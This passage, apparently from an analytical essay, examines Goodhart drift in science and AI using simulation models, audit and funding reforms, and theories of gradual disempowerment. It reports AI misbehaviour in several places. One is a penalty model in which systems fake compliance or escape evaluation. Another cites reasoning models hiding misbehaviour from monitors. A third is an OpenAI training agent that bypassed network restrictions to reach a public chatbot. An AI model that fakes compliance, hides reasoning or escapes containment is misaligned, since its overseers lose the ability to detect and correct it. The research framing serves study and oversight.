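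Selection would then spread concern for the goal where chasing the proxy does some good anyway, and remove it where chasing the proxy does damage, which are the cases that worry people most. Braganza found a related problem in the simulations. When γ was above 90°, adding concern for the goal improved goal performance but could lower proxy performance, so managers who saw only the proxy might judge their most conscientious staff to be poor performers.

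### Agents that look further ahead

Braganza's agents compare their current options and don't plan ahead. *Understanding Proxy Failure* examines planning directly in seven simulated experiments. Its agents learn by trial and error and sometimes find shortcuts that raise the proxy without serving the goal. Agents found more of these shortcuts when they planned further ahead, explored more, or knew less at the start about how to do the task.

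Planning helps agents exploit shortcuts because many shortcuts don't bring rewards immediately. Suppose a job lasts eight rounds and honest work earns 1 point per round. A shortcut earns nothing for three rounds while the agent sets it up, then 5 points per round for the next four. An agent that looks three rounds ahead stays honest, because the shortcut would earn 0 points and honest work would earn 3. An agent that looks five rounds ahead takes the shortcut, because it would earn 10 points instead of 5.

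The high-effort state in Stewart and Plotkin's model could break down if laboratories had this kind of foresight. Careful laboratories stay careful partly because each small cut in effort reduces their publications, and they can't see that they would publish much more at minimal effort. A laboratory that could calculate its output at every level of effort would cut its effort directly to the minimum.

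Looking still further ahead can have the opposite effect. Suppose the shortcut also causes 30 points of damage in round 8. An agent that foresees all eight rounds, and will bear the damage itself, compares −10 from the shortcut with 8 from honesty and stays honest. *Balancing long-term and short-term strategies in a sustainability game* (Bertolotti and Roman, 2024) simulates players on a network who face short-term political threats as well as long-term sustainability problems. The results suggest that societies can collapse when players cannot process long-term information, in which case better foresight would help.

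But foresight restrains an agent only if it cares about the damage it foresees. Suppose ten agents share the damage from each shortcut equally. An agent that takes the shortcut bears only 3 of the 30 points of damage it causes, so it expects 20 − 3 = 17, compared with 8 for honest work. If all ten reason this way, each ends with −10, even though each reasoned correctly, foresaw the result, and could not have improved its own score by staying honest.

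If each agent counts a point lost by someone else as half a point lost by itself, the shortcut is worth 20 − 3 − 13.5 = 3.5, so the agent prefers honest work. Any weight above one third on others' losses leads to the same choice. The table shows what agents choose under each combination.

| Rounds the agent looks ahead | Bears all the damage | Shares it and cares only about itself | Shares it and counts others' losses at half |
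|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| 5 | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| 8 | Honest | Shortcut | Honest |

Moderate foresight is the worst case in all three columns. Agents with moderate foresight see the shortcut but not the damage, so even those who care about others take it. When the damage is shared, agents need both full foresight and concern for others to avoid the shortcut. If AI systems plan further ahead than the people they replace, they may therefore increase or reduce the drift, depending on whether they foresee the damage and give it any weight.

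Imitation can also spread or suppress a shortcut, depending on whom agents copy. Smaldino and McElreath expect that copying the most successful laboratories would only speed up the decline. In *Understanding Proxy Failure*, however, agents that copied whatever was common around them tended to abandon shortcuts when they had many neighbors. A new shortcut is rare at first, so copying the majority works against it. This protection was weaker when the first agent to find a shortcut had many connections, and the shortcut then spread faster and lasted longer. Shortcuts also spread more readily in dense networks and in networks divided into distinct groups.

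Even far-sighted agents who care about others may not last under competition. In the eight-round example, an honest agent has 7 points after round 7, and one that took the shortcut has 20. If the lowest scorers drop out then, the honest agents are gone before the damage arrives, and their successors learn from the agents that caused it.

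## Can audits, penalties and reforms stop the drift in these models?

In the eight-round example, nobody checks how agents earn their points, so an agent that takes the shortcut loses nothing until the damage arrives. Smaldino and McElreath's basic model of science does not check this either. The program copies laboratories that publish a lot, whether 36 or 88 percent of published findings are false.

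In a competition model without correction, false findings pile up but don't affect which laboratory the program copies next, so nothing slows the decline. Smaldino and McElreath tested one correction, a heavy penalty for findings that failed to replicate, but it only delayed the fall in effort. Other researchers have since added different corrections to the model, and several of them work.

### Reforms by journals and funders

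Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, change what journals publish and whom funders support, but not how universities hire, because journals and funders can change their practices faster. The laboratories that publish most therefore still produce the most successors.

Each of 100 laboratories has a false-positive rate, the chance that it reports a false hypothesis as true. The rate starts at 5 percent, and each laboratory has enough money for ten studies. Each step then works like this:

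1. Every laboratory with money tests a hypothesis. One hypothesis in ten is true, and a laboratory recognizes a true one 80 percent of the time.
2. Journals accept every positive result and a share p of negative ones, but reviewers block a wrong result with probability r.
3. As in the 2016 model, an old laboratory closes and a copy of a highly published one replaces it, here with a small random change in the false-positive rate.
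4. Ten random laboratories apply for a grant, and one of them wins enough money for between 10 and 85 more studies, depending on the setting.

Smaldino and colleagues ran each setting 50 times. In this version of the model, careful work takes no extra time, and they concede that this assumption probably makes the reforms look more effective than they would be.

When funders chose the applicant with the most publications, false-positive rates rose as in the original model. Awarding grants entirely by lottery slowed the rise, but the rates ended just as high because a random choice can't counteract the pressure from hiring. Giving every grant to the applicant with the lowest false-positive rate kept the rates low, especially when grants were small. When grants were very large, methods could decline even under this policy, because a laboratory that won a grant early could publish for a long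 time before it needed another.

The reforms to journals mostly failed on their own. The publication rules explain why. Suppose a laboratory becomes slightly more careless and reports a false hypothesis as true, where it would once have reported a correct negative result. Journals publish the false positive with probability 1 − r, and they would have published the negative result with probability p. On average, carelessness therefore brings more publications whenever

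p + r < 1

Either reform can remove the advantage alone, but only if journals publish every negative result or reviewers catch every error. Simulations by Smaldino and colleagues fit this: without funding for rigor, each reform alone lowered laboratories' false-positive rates only when it was close to perfect. Each reform worked better when combined with the other, but the rates still stayed high at most of the settings tried.

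Better peer review can also reduce the share of published findings that are false without improving how laboratories work. Suppose every laboratory reports all false hypotheses as true and recognizes 80 percent of the true ones. If reviewers catch no errors, 92 percent of published findings are false. If they block 80 percent of errors, the share falls to 69 percent. But even with that review, such a laboratory publishes nearly three times as much as one with a 5 percent false-positive rate, so the simulation keeps copying it.

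Every combination that worked included some funding for rigor. A funder could give a fifth of its grants to the most rigorous applicants and distribute the rest by lottery, or it could hold a lottery that excludes only laboratories with false-positive rates above 30 percent. In many cases the second policy cut the share of false findings by 60 percent compared with an open lottery. This lenient limit is enough because an excluded laboratory spends its starting money and then stops publishing, so the program seldom copies it. Once funders rewarded rigor, even modest improvements in peer review or in the publication of negative results helped, and they helped most when grants were large.

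These findings are fairly robust within the model. The pattern was similar when half of all hypotheses were true, and when the program could copy any laboratory, with a probability proportional to its publications. The second check is useful because replication's failure to stop the drift in the 2016 model probably depended in part on copying only the top scorer.

However, the funder in the simulation reads each laboratory's false-positive rate directly, which no real funder can do. Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that rigor is hard to judge and that laboratories could game an automated assessment. A funder who relied on a proxy for rigor would therefore face the same problem with a new measure. The 30 percent bar reduces this difficulty, because it is easier to spot very careless work than to rank careful laboratories.

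### Random audits

An auditor can examine a small sample of laboratories, whereas a funder has to judge every applicant. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, reproduced the 2016 simulation and added an auditor. At regular intervals the auditor picks a random laboratory with at least 50 papers and learns its true false-positive rate. If the rate is among the worst third, the laboratory closes. Each audited laboratory also raises its effort by 5 points on the 100-point scale, as do the laboratory it copied and those that copied it.

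Barnett and colleagues ran each scenario 500 times for 800,000 cycles and counted the runs that avoided a collapse to the worst possible false-positive rate. Unless the table gives other values, effort starts at 75 and the auditor works every 75 cycles, checking 1.35 percent of all papers.

| Scenario | Runs that avoided collapse |
|---|---|
| No audits | 0.2% |
| Audits every 150 cycles (0.59% of papers) | 18.0% |
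| Audits every 75 cycles (1.35% of papers) | 71.4% |
| Audits every 50 cycles (1.94% of papers) | 95.0% |
| No laboratory closes after an audit | 90.0% |
| Laboratories don't raise their effort after an audit | 0.4% |
| Laboratories raise their effort by 1 | 100.0% |
| Laboratories raise their effort by 10 | 9.3% |
| Effort starts at 50 | 0.0% |

Auditing fewer than 2 papers in 100 prevented the collapse in nearly every run. Audits worked better when bad laboratories were not closed, perhaps because the program replaces each closed laboratory with a copy of one that publishes a lot. The benefit came from the extra effort that laboratories were assumed to make in response to audits. If they ignore the audits, the result is almost the same as having none.

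The reaction of related laboratories matters too. When only the audited laboratory improved, 5.3 percent of runs avoided collapse, compared with 42.6 percent when only its parents and children improved. Barnett and colleagues' text gives the audited laboratory more credit than these figures support. To be effective, a real audit would therefore have to worry many laboratories that the auditor never visits.

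Raising effort too much also backfired. A laboratory that raised its effort by 10 points published noticeably less, and because the program still copied whichever laboratory published most, the laboratory's careful methods died out. A rise of 1 point reduced its output only slightly and prevented every collapse.

The auditor's errors did little harm. Misjudging the number of false positives by about 20 percent left the success rate at 76.4 percent, because an error of that size matters less over 50 or more papers. When the auditor also examined laboratories with only 25 papers, the rate fell to 39.5 percent, because some good laboratories closed through bad luck.

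A more realistic auditor, who could detect only the quarter of false-positive papers with visible mistakes, still reduced false positives from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers. Barnett and colleagues estimate that auditing 1.94 percent of the papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health would cost $15.9 million a year.

In the last row of the table, audits at this level preserved good methods but never saved a field whose laboratories began at an effort of 50. Barnett and colleagues concede that real science may already be in that position and would then need far more auditing than they priced. They recommend a trial with five to ten laboratories. Science Foundation Ireland had already begun random audits by then, and *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* later examined whether audits are feasible in academic laboratories.

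### Penalties for AI systems

Developers and customers also select among AI systems by choosing which ones to deploy, fund and build on. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model what happens when people use these choices to punish systems that don't serve them. In the model, an AI system leaves m successors if nothing limits it. People evaluate each system, with probability ε of misjudging it, and a system they judge to be self-directed loses a share π of its successors.

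Four types compete, and each passes its behavior on to its successors:

| Type | Behavior | Successors, as a share of m |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Serves its own spread | 1 − (1 − ε)π |
| Compliant | Really helps people, at a cost c | (1 − c)(1 − επ) |
| Display | Self-directed, but pays c_D to look compliant | 1 − c_D |
| Escape | Pays c_E to spread outside people's control | 1 − c_E |

The compliant type grows fastest only if the penalty lies between two bounds:

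c/(1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (min(c_D, c_E) − c)/(ε(1 − c))

The penalty for not helping people must be larger than what a system gives up by helping them, and larger still if some self-directed systems pass the evaluation by mistake.

The upper bound exists because people sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake. A harsher penalty makes those mistakes worse for compliant systems, but it doesn't affect a system that has used resources to look compliant or to avoid evaluation altogether. Beyond some point, a system does better by protecting itself in one of these ways than by behaving well and risking punishment by mistake.

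Lo and Zhao give an example with c = 0.10, ε = 0.10, c_D = 0.15 and c_E = 0.20, where compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. At a penalty of 0.9, the self-directed type keeps 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 of its successors and the compliant type keeps 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.819. Display keeps 0.85 and escape 0.80, so display wins. Its lead over compliance is less than 4 percent per generation, but if the two started in equal numbers, display systems would outnumber compliant ones by about six to one after 50 generations. At a penalty of 0.3, compliance keeps 0.873 and wins.

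With the same costs, no penalty works if people misjudge more than about 27 percent of systems, because the lower bound then exceeds the upper one. No penalty works either if looking compliant costs less than being compliant, however accurate the evaluation is otherwise. The upper bound stops mattering if people misjudge fewer than about 5.6 percent of systems, or if display costs 0.20 instead of 0.15. Reducing errors and raising the cost of evasion are therefore alternatives to raising the penalty, and neither has a comparable drawback in the model.

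In the audit simulation, demanding too much improvement also put the laboratories that complied at a disadvantage. Correction can be too weak, but in both models it can also fail by making good behavior uncompetitive. Lo and Zhao present their bounds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has measured costs like c or c_D for real AI systems. They cite an experiment in which developers penalized reasoning models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehavior instead of stopping.

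### Tests that adapt

The evaluation in Lo and Zhao's model never changes, but *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) lets the test change as the AI population evolves. Each simulated AI model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, one for how good it looks on a test and one for its true value to the world. Models with higher test scores leave more descendants, and true value has no direct effect on selection.

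Some beliefs are benign and some are deceptive, meaning that they look good but do harm. In the more complex simulations, the two groups look equally good on average, so a high test score does little to separate them. Even when only 10 percent of the initial beliefs were deceptive, about 32 percent of those in the final population were.

Eicher then varied the testing, with about 50 runs per scenario, and compared each result with a fixed test:

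- Changing how much of the range of beliefs the questions covered made no significant difference to test scores.
- More similar questions raised scores by 0.137.
- Random changes in what models inherit (mutation) raised scores by 0.150.
- A test that kept adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value by 0.060.
- Evaluators who gradually became better at telling good beliefs from bad cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. Test scores fell by 0.101, and true value rose by 0.048, just short of statistical significance.
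- Adaptive questions, improving evaluators and mutation together raised true value by 0.122 and cut deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points, with no significant change in scores.

On this scale, benign beliefs have an average true value of 0.7 and deceptive ones −0.7, so even the best gain is modest. Eicher concludes that no single change is enough, which holds for the changes tested. But Eicher didn't test them in pairs, so improving evaluators and mutation might work as well without the adaptive questions.

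Eicher also treats the lower test scores under improving evaluators as a serious economic cost. They may be one for a developer whose sales depend on scores. But the score is the proxy here, and a better evaluator should give lower scores to beliefs that only look good. The finding that adaptive questions fail on their own is more informative. It resembles the blind switching between proxies in the two-good example, where changing the measure could not replace knowing what was missing.

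### Correctors with their own incentives

All of these simulations impose correction from outside. The funder knows which laboratories are careless, the auditor never runs out of money, and Eicher's evaluators improve on schedule without using any resources. The funder, auditor and evaluators do not compete for anything or change their methods after a failure. The simulations can therefore show that a certain kind of correction would stop the drift if somebody supplied it, but they cannot show that anyone would supply it.

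Lo and Zhao do examine the incentive to evaluate AI systems carefully in another part of their paper, where people can direct their help toward systems that serve them, for instance when deciding which to restore after a breakdown. Judging the systems takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit. Suppose careful evaluation costs a company 3 and produces benefits worth 10, spread evenly over ten companies. The company gets back 1, so it loses 2 by evaluating, although the group gains 7. When the benefits are entirely shared, evaluators die out in Lo and Zhao's model. If evaluators keep some extra benefit for themselves, evaluation can survive, but only if enough people are already doing it.

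Delay is another weakness of real correctors. In the audit simulation, doubling the interval between audits from 75 to 150 cycles cut the success rate from 71 to 18 percent. Audits failed when effort started at 50, which suggests that an auditor who waits until standards have slipped that far is too late.

Real institutions can also learn, unlike these simulated correctors. An audit office can audit more often if it sees false findings rising, or change how it examines laboratories if it has been misjudging them. Correction might therefore be more effective in practice than the simulations imply, provided the institution notices its failures and has a reason to act on them.

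### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A recent case at OpenAI involved learning, error and mixed incentives. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in a training run was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later.

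OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. It admitted that its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe, had relied on the network restrictions holding. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a mechanism for stopping the model also failed. The training had already penalized this kind of behavior, but the penalty did not prevent it. One incident is not enough to determine whether the penalty was too weak, too strong or irrelevant.

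OpenAI then changed its rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28), it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but conceded that such documents are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Under the rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18), frontier models train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

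The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described procedures in August that gave monitoring 30 minutes to raise an alert and staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause.

A company detected a failure, stopped profitable work and rewrote its rules within two months. This one case is enough to refute the assumption that nobody ever corrects anything. But we can't tell from it how often such corrections happen, since the public knows about this one only because the monitoring worked, and a failure that nobody detected would leave no case to study. It is also too early to know whether the new rules will prevent the next failure.

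The earlier record gives reason for doubt. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was already rewriting its main safety document by August (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), but the September failure still followed. OpenAI described that failure as less serious than earlier incidents, though it expects to pause again. The lower severity may mean that the first round of changes helped, but two incidents are too few to rule out luck.

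The failure was also much easier to notice than collective Goodhart drift, because an agent either reaches the internet or it doesn't, and software can raise an alarm when it does. There is no such clear threshold for a slow rise in the share of false findings, or for a recommendation system that gradually crowds out community well-being, so a company that responds to a breach within minutes might not respond for years to a decline of half a percent at a time.

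Competition may also discourage the next pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic maintained that its most capable models would need no pause if developers followed the safeguards it had set out. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that Anthropic had once pledged to pause in similar circumstances but withdrew the pledge in February, arguing that the world becomes less safe if one laboratory stops while its rivals race. This resembles the problem in Lo and Zhao's model, since the company that pauses bears the loss while everyone shares the safety. Condon also describes pressure from lawmakers and experts, which encourages pausing.

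One response is to have outsiders do some of the checking. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, with rules for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. These assessors don't lose sales when a model is late. But the program is OpenAI's own pilot, so OpenAI can decide whether it continues.

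## Is permanent loss of control a result or an assumption?

OpenAI could stop its training runs in September 2026 because its staff still understood them and had the authority to intervene. People who predict a permanent loss of control expect institutions to lose that understanding and authority and never regain them. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) expresses this prediction as an equation.

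Sahoo writes about government after AGI arrives, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In this account, AI-run media amplify whatever is most alarming, so governments rush from crisis to crisis and neglect risks that build slowly. Experts in prevention leave or move to emergency work. Human judgment starts to look slow and expensive, governments hand more decisions to AI, and officials get less practice at making them.

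### A model in which capacity never rises

Let C stand for human capacity, the ability of institutions to contest and change what AI systems recommend. Each year it changes as follows:

next year's C = C × (1 − δD − α)

D, the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, rises as their capacity, C, falls. Full delegation reduces C by a fraction δ each year, and disuse reduces it by a further fraction α in years when people don't use their capacity. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. With full delegation and no use, C keeps 83 percent of its value each year and falls below half its initial value in four years.

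Sahoo reports that capacity reaches an "irreversibility threshold" after 15 to 20 years. With slower rates of loss (0.03 and 0.02) it takes 40 to 50 years, and with faster rates (0.15 for both) it takes 8 to 12 years. Sahoo concludes that the timing is uncertain but the end point is robust.

The multiplier, however, can never exceed 1 for any positive δ and α, so capacity can stay level or fall but cannot rise. The multiplier equals 1 only when people delegate nothing and use their capacity. The end point is robust because of the model's structure, as it was in the equation dH/dt = −kH.

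The threshold does not appear in the equation. C shrinks by the same rule above and below it, so the first 1 percent of capacity that people lose is as permanent as the last. Sahoo also doesn't give the threshold a value, although the dates depend on it. If governments delegated everything from the start, C would reach a threshold of 0.5 in four years, while reaching the threshold in 15 to 20 years would imply a value between about 0.06 and 0.02.

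Ordinary safeguards, such as registers in which people can contest AI decisions, delay the threshold from about 18 years to about 25 in Sahoo's results. They do not lead to recovery, and in this equation they cannot, because a safeguard can at best stop the loss by reducing delegation or keeping capacity in use.

Yet Sahoo reports that capacity recovers under a package of four reforms, which includes protected budgets for prevention and decisions reserved for people. The equation can't produce that recovery, even with no delegation. Either the simulation contains a way of rebuilding capacity that the equation lacks, or the recovery curve comes from somewhere else. If the simulation includes rebuilding, the strength of that rebuilding should also affect where the other scenarios end.

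Sahoo expects no recovery in the ordinary case because rebuilding expertise takes years of investment, and institutions that can get quicker results from AI won't pay for it. Sahoo cites US federal spending on prevention, which fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 in constant dollars and did not recover when the economy did. These figures suggest that neglect can last a long time, but Congress could restore the money in a single budget, so they are better evidence of unwillingness to rebuild than of inability.

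### Two ways of rebuilding

Adding the rebuilding term from the first section's example of human control shows how much depends on the omission. Keep the worst case, with full delegation and unused capacity, so people lose 17 percent of their capacity each year:

yearly change in C = −0.17C + r(1 − C)

Capacity now settles at r/(r + 0.17). When r = 0.05, people keep about 23% of their capacity, and a society that had lost all of it would recover to the same level.

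This version assumes that people can rebuild from nothing, perhaps with schools and written records. If only surviving experts can train new ones, the rebuilding term has to shrink along with C:

yearly change in C = −0.17C + rC(1 − C)

Capacity then settles at 1 − 0.17/r, which is about 0.43 when r = 0.30. If r is below 0.17, experts disappear faster than they can train successors, and capacity falls to zero.

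| r | Final capacity if people can rebuild from nothing | Final capacity if rebuilding needs surviving experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Whether the loss is permanent therefore depends on whether people need some remaining capacity to rebuild the rest. The difference is largest if people later stop delegating and use their capacity again, which ends the yearly loss. At r = 0.05, a society that can rebuild from nothing regains half its capacity in about 14 years. If it needs experts to rebuild, regaining half takes roughly 90 years when 1 percent of the original capacity survives, and capacity never returns when no experts survive.

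A single country that had lost its experts could bring in others from abroad, but only if other countries had kept theirs. Drift across a whole population of institutions is more dangerous because, when they all delegate the same work at the same time, there may be nobody left to teach it.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) combines the two kinds of rebuilding. In its model, people learn only by doing tasks themselves, and they learn faster the more skill they still have. A small constant ε, set at 0.01, represents what education can restore when no skill is left. The paper concludes that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover.

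That conclusion depends heavily on the learning rate. Recovery from zero starts slowly, then speeds up because regained skill makes further learning faster. By their formula, people who stop delegating regain half of full capability after about 4.6 divided by the learning rate. That is 46 years at a rate of 0.10 a year, or about 350 years at 0.013, the rate Park and colleagues estimate from international school tests, if that rate is also yearly. Preparation also shortens recovery. In their sensitivity test, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cut the recovery time from 77.8 units to 28.0, so they recommend maintaining documentation, training programs and apprenticeships.

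### When two stable outcomes can coexist

A system has a point of no return only if it has two stable outcomes with a boundary between them, so that capacity recovers from a setback on one side and keeps falling on the other. Slow recovery alone does not create that boundary. Neither rebuilding equation has one, because for a given r each leads to the same outcome from any positive starting level. Sahoo describes two stable outcomes, but under the published equation even slight delegation keeps capacity falling. High capacity can last only if delegation is exactly zero, and even then it would not return after a setback.

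A boundary does arise in the model of Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. A learner does some tasks alone and gives the rest to AI. Practice raises the learner's skill toward 1, and delegation lets it decay toward 0. If the learner always delegates the same share p, skill settles at

(1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

where Δ is the strength of the decay. With Δ = 2, anyone who delegates half of the tasks ends with a skill of one third, whatever their skill was at the start.

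The result is different when learners delegate more as long as AI outperforms them, and less when it doesn't. As their skill falls, the AI looks better by comparison, so they delegate more, practice less and lose more skill. Rising skill reinforces itself in the same way. Learners therefore end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything.

Suppose the AI and the learner both start with a skill of 0.5. By Huang and Vishnoi's formula, the boundary is then at delegating one third of tasks. A learner who begins by delegating 30 percent ends up with full skill, and one who begins at 40 percent eventually loses all skill. Better AI makes the safe range smaller. If both start with a skill of 0.9, the boundary is at about 5 percent.

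A limit on delegation can prevent the bad outcome altogether. If the AI's skill is 0.5 and nobody may delegate more than 30 percent, even a weak learner's skill climbs toward 0.54. Once their skill passes 0.5, they are better than the AI, so they delegate less and their skill keeps rising. With a limit of 40 percent, a weak learner doesn't overtake the AI but ends up with a skill of about 0.43 instead of zero.

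A similar loop can operate in a whole society. Let AI take over whatever people can no longer do, so D = 1 − C, and let rebuilding require both surviving experts and practice. Also include an outside source, such as a school system, that restores a share s of the missing capacity each year however much people delegate:

yearly change in C = 0.30C(1 − C)(1 − D) − 0.17CD + s(1 − C)

Without outside training, capacity recovers fully if it starts above about 0.57 and collapses to zero if it starts below. With outside training of one percentage point a year (s = 0.01), the threshold falls to 0.50, and capacity that starts below it settles at about 0.07. Above about s = 0.024, capacity recovers from any level, though this can take many decades. A difference of one or two percentage points a year in outside training can therefore determine whether the loss is permanent.

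Park and colleagues allow no such source. In their equation, education works only through the tasks that people still do themselves, so it stops when people delegate everything, and the state of full dependence remains stable however large ε is. Policy still has a strong effect in their simulations. When the AI's capability is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, human capability settles at 0.16 without any rule and at 0.53 if people must do 40 percent of tasks without AI. Park and colleagues also say that current evidence supports their rates of skill decay but not the critical threshold or the two stable outcomes.

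An economic model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar can produce a comparable outcome, in which society's shared knowledge shrinks until it settles at a low level. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows, and that contribution is lost if AI gives them the answer without adding anything itself. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that this collapse requires people to cut back their own effort sharply as AI improves, and nobody has measured how sharply they do. It also questions the model's assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge.

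### Does supervising AI wear people down?

There is evidence that people lose skills they stop using. Park and colleagues cite a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who found 21 percent fewer precancerous growths without AI after 12 weeks of working with it. In another cited study, students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions scored 17 percent lower than a control group on an exam without it. When the AI gave hints instead of answers, scores did not decline. A single test after a few sessions or weeks can show a loss of skill, but not whether practice would restore it.

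Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervision itself does this damage. AI agents carry out many steps on their own and ask a person to approve some of them. The agents produce more material than anyone can read, and after dozens of requests people approve without looking closely. Programmers fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also do less of the underlying work, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the better a machine runs, the less prepared its operator is for the rare emergency.

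Goodhart's law could make the problem worse. Developers may count approvals as successes and train agents to get more of them. If tired supervisors approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training will favor such plans, which are harder to check properly. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop only as a possibility and don't measure it, but it would directly undermine correction. The auditors in the simulations of science never got worse at auditing, but if real auditors do, correction will weaken as people come to need it more.

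One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its supervisor has to follow a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust.

These are good reasons to expect supervision to get harder, but they don't show that the decline is permanent. Mitchell and colleagues themselves propose regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, enforced breaks, and planted errors to test whether supervisors are still paying attention. Several of these measures work even after a supervisor's judgment has slipped, because an employer can schedule them in advance. But they take time, and early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. An employer under competitive pressure may drop such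 measures for the same reasons it delegated in the first place.

### Would people resist in time?

The equations also leave out politics. Jedlička expects that people who feel they are losing a freedom will try to restore it, which psychologists call reactance, and that some will organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand limits on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organize.

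Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because their laws and institutions differ. The European Union, for instance, may protect workers more than the United States does. If so, people could lose control in one country but keep it in another, which could then supply the experts that the first country needs to recover.

Resistance may still fail. Jedlička notes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry may defend it. Jedlička also concedes that people could lose control permanently if AI systems are more intelligent than humans.

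Kulveit and colleagues would reply that human leverage falls as human labor matters less. A strike by people who produce most of a country's output stops its economy, but a strike causes little disruption if the strikers produce only 2 percent. A government with automated police and soldiers also has less reason to fear that they will refuse orders. Leverage need not fall as fast as the importance of labor, since retired people don't work but still have votes and savings. But they keep these only if the state continues to enforce their rights.

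The disagreement is over the form of the rebuilding term. If people push back harder the more control they lose, resistance behaves like r(1 − C) and is strongest when they have almost none left. If they also need leverage to succeed, it behaves more like rC(1 − C), which peaks when they have lost half of their control and then declines. Protest would then be most effective midway through the loss, and people who waited until the loss was obvious to everyone might be too late.

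### Whose control would people lose?

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI replaces all human labor, wages disappear, but owners of capital still earn income from it. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, so they could coordinate to stop a process that threatened them all. If their AI systems are aligned, reliably doing what people intend, those systems would also warn them. The post concludes that convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a small group. It guesses that a loss of control by everyone, despite aligned AI, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

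It also argues that a slow problem gives people time to study it and respond, with AI's help. The partial misalignment that gradual drift seems to require may not last. AI systems aligned well enough to help with alignment research would make later systems better aligned, while badly misaligned systems would make little progress or might sabotage the work. This is another system with two stable outcomes, and in one of them the process corrects the misalignment.

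But the post also sketches a scenario in which things go wrong without any AI system seeking power. About 20 leading AI companies, spread across several rival blocs of countries, compete with one another. Most customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, and they adopt beliefs that excuse their choice. Those who insist on truthful AI use less of it and found fewer companies, so they control a shrinking share of the economy. The outcome is mainly due to selection, as it is in the models of competing laboratories. More time to respond helps little if people no longer want to hear the warnings.

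Sahoo's single number C cannot represent this dispute. If a few hundred officials and executives keep full control and everyone else has none, average capacity is close to zero, even though somebody could still reverse the process. The loss might still be permanent for everyone else, because those in charge would have little reason to give power back.

### The end state in RAND's coalition model

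A model from the research organization RAND does track who holds power. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) base it on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

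In a committee of five people that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the members one by one.

| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

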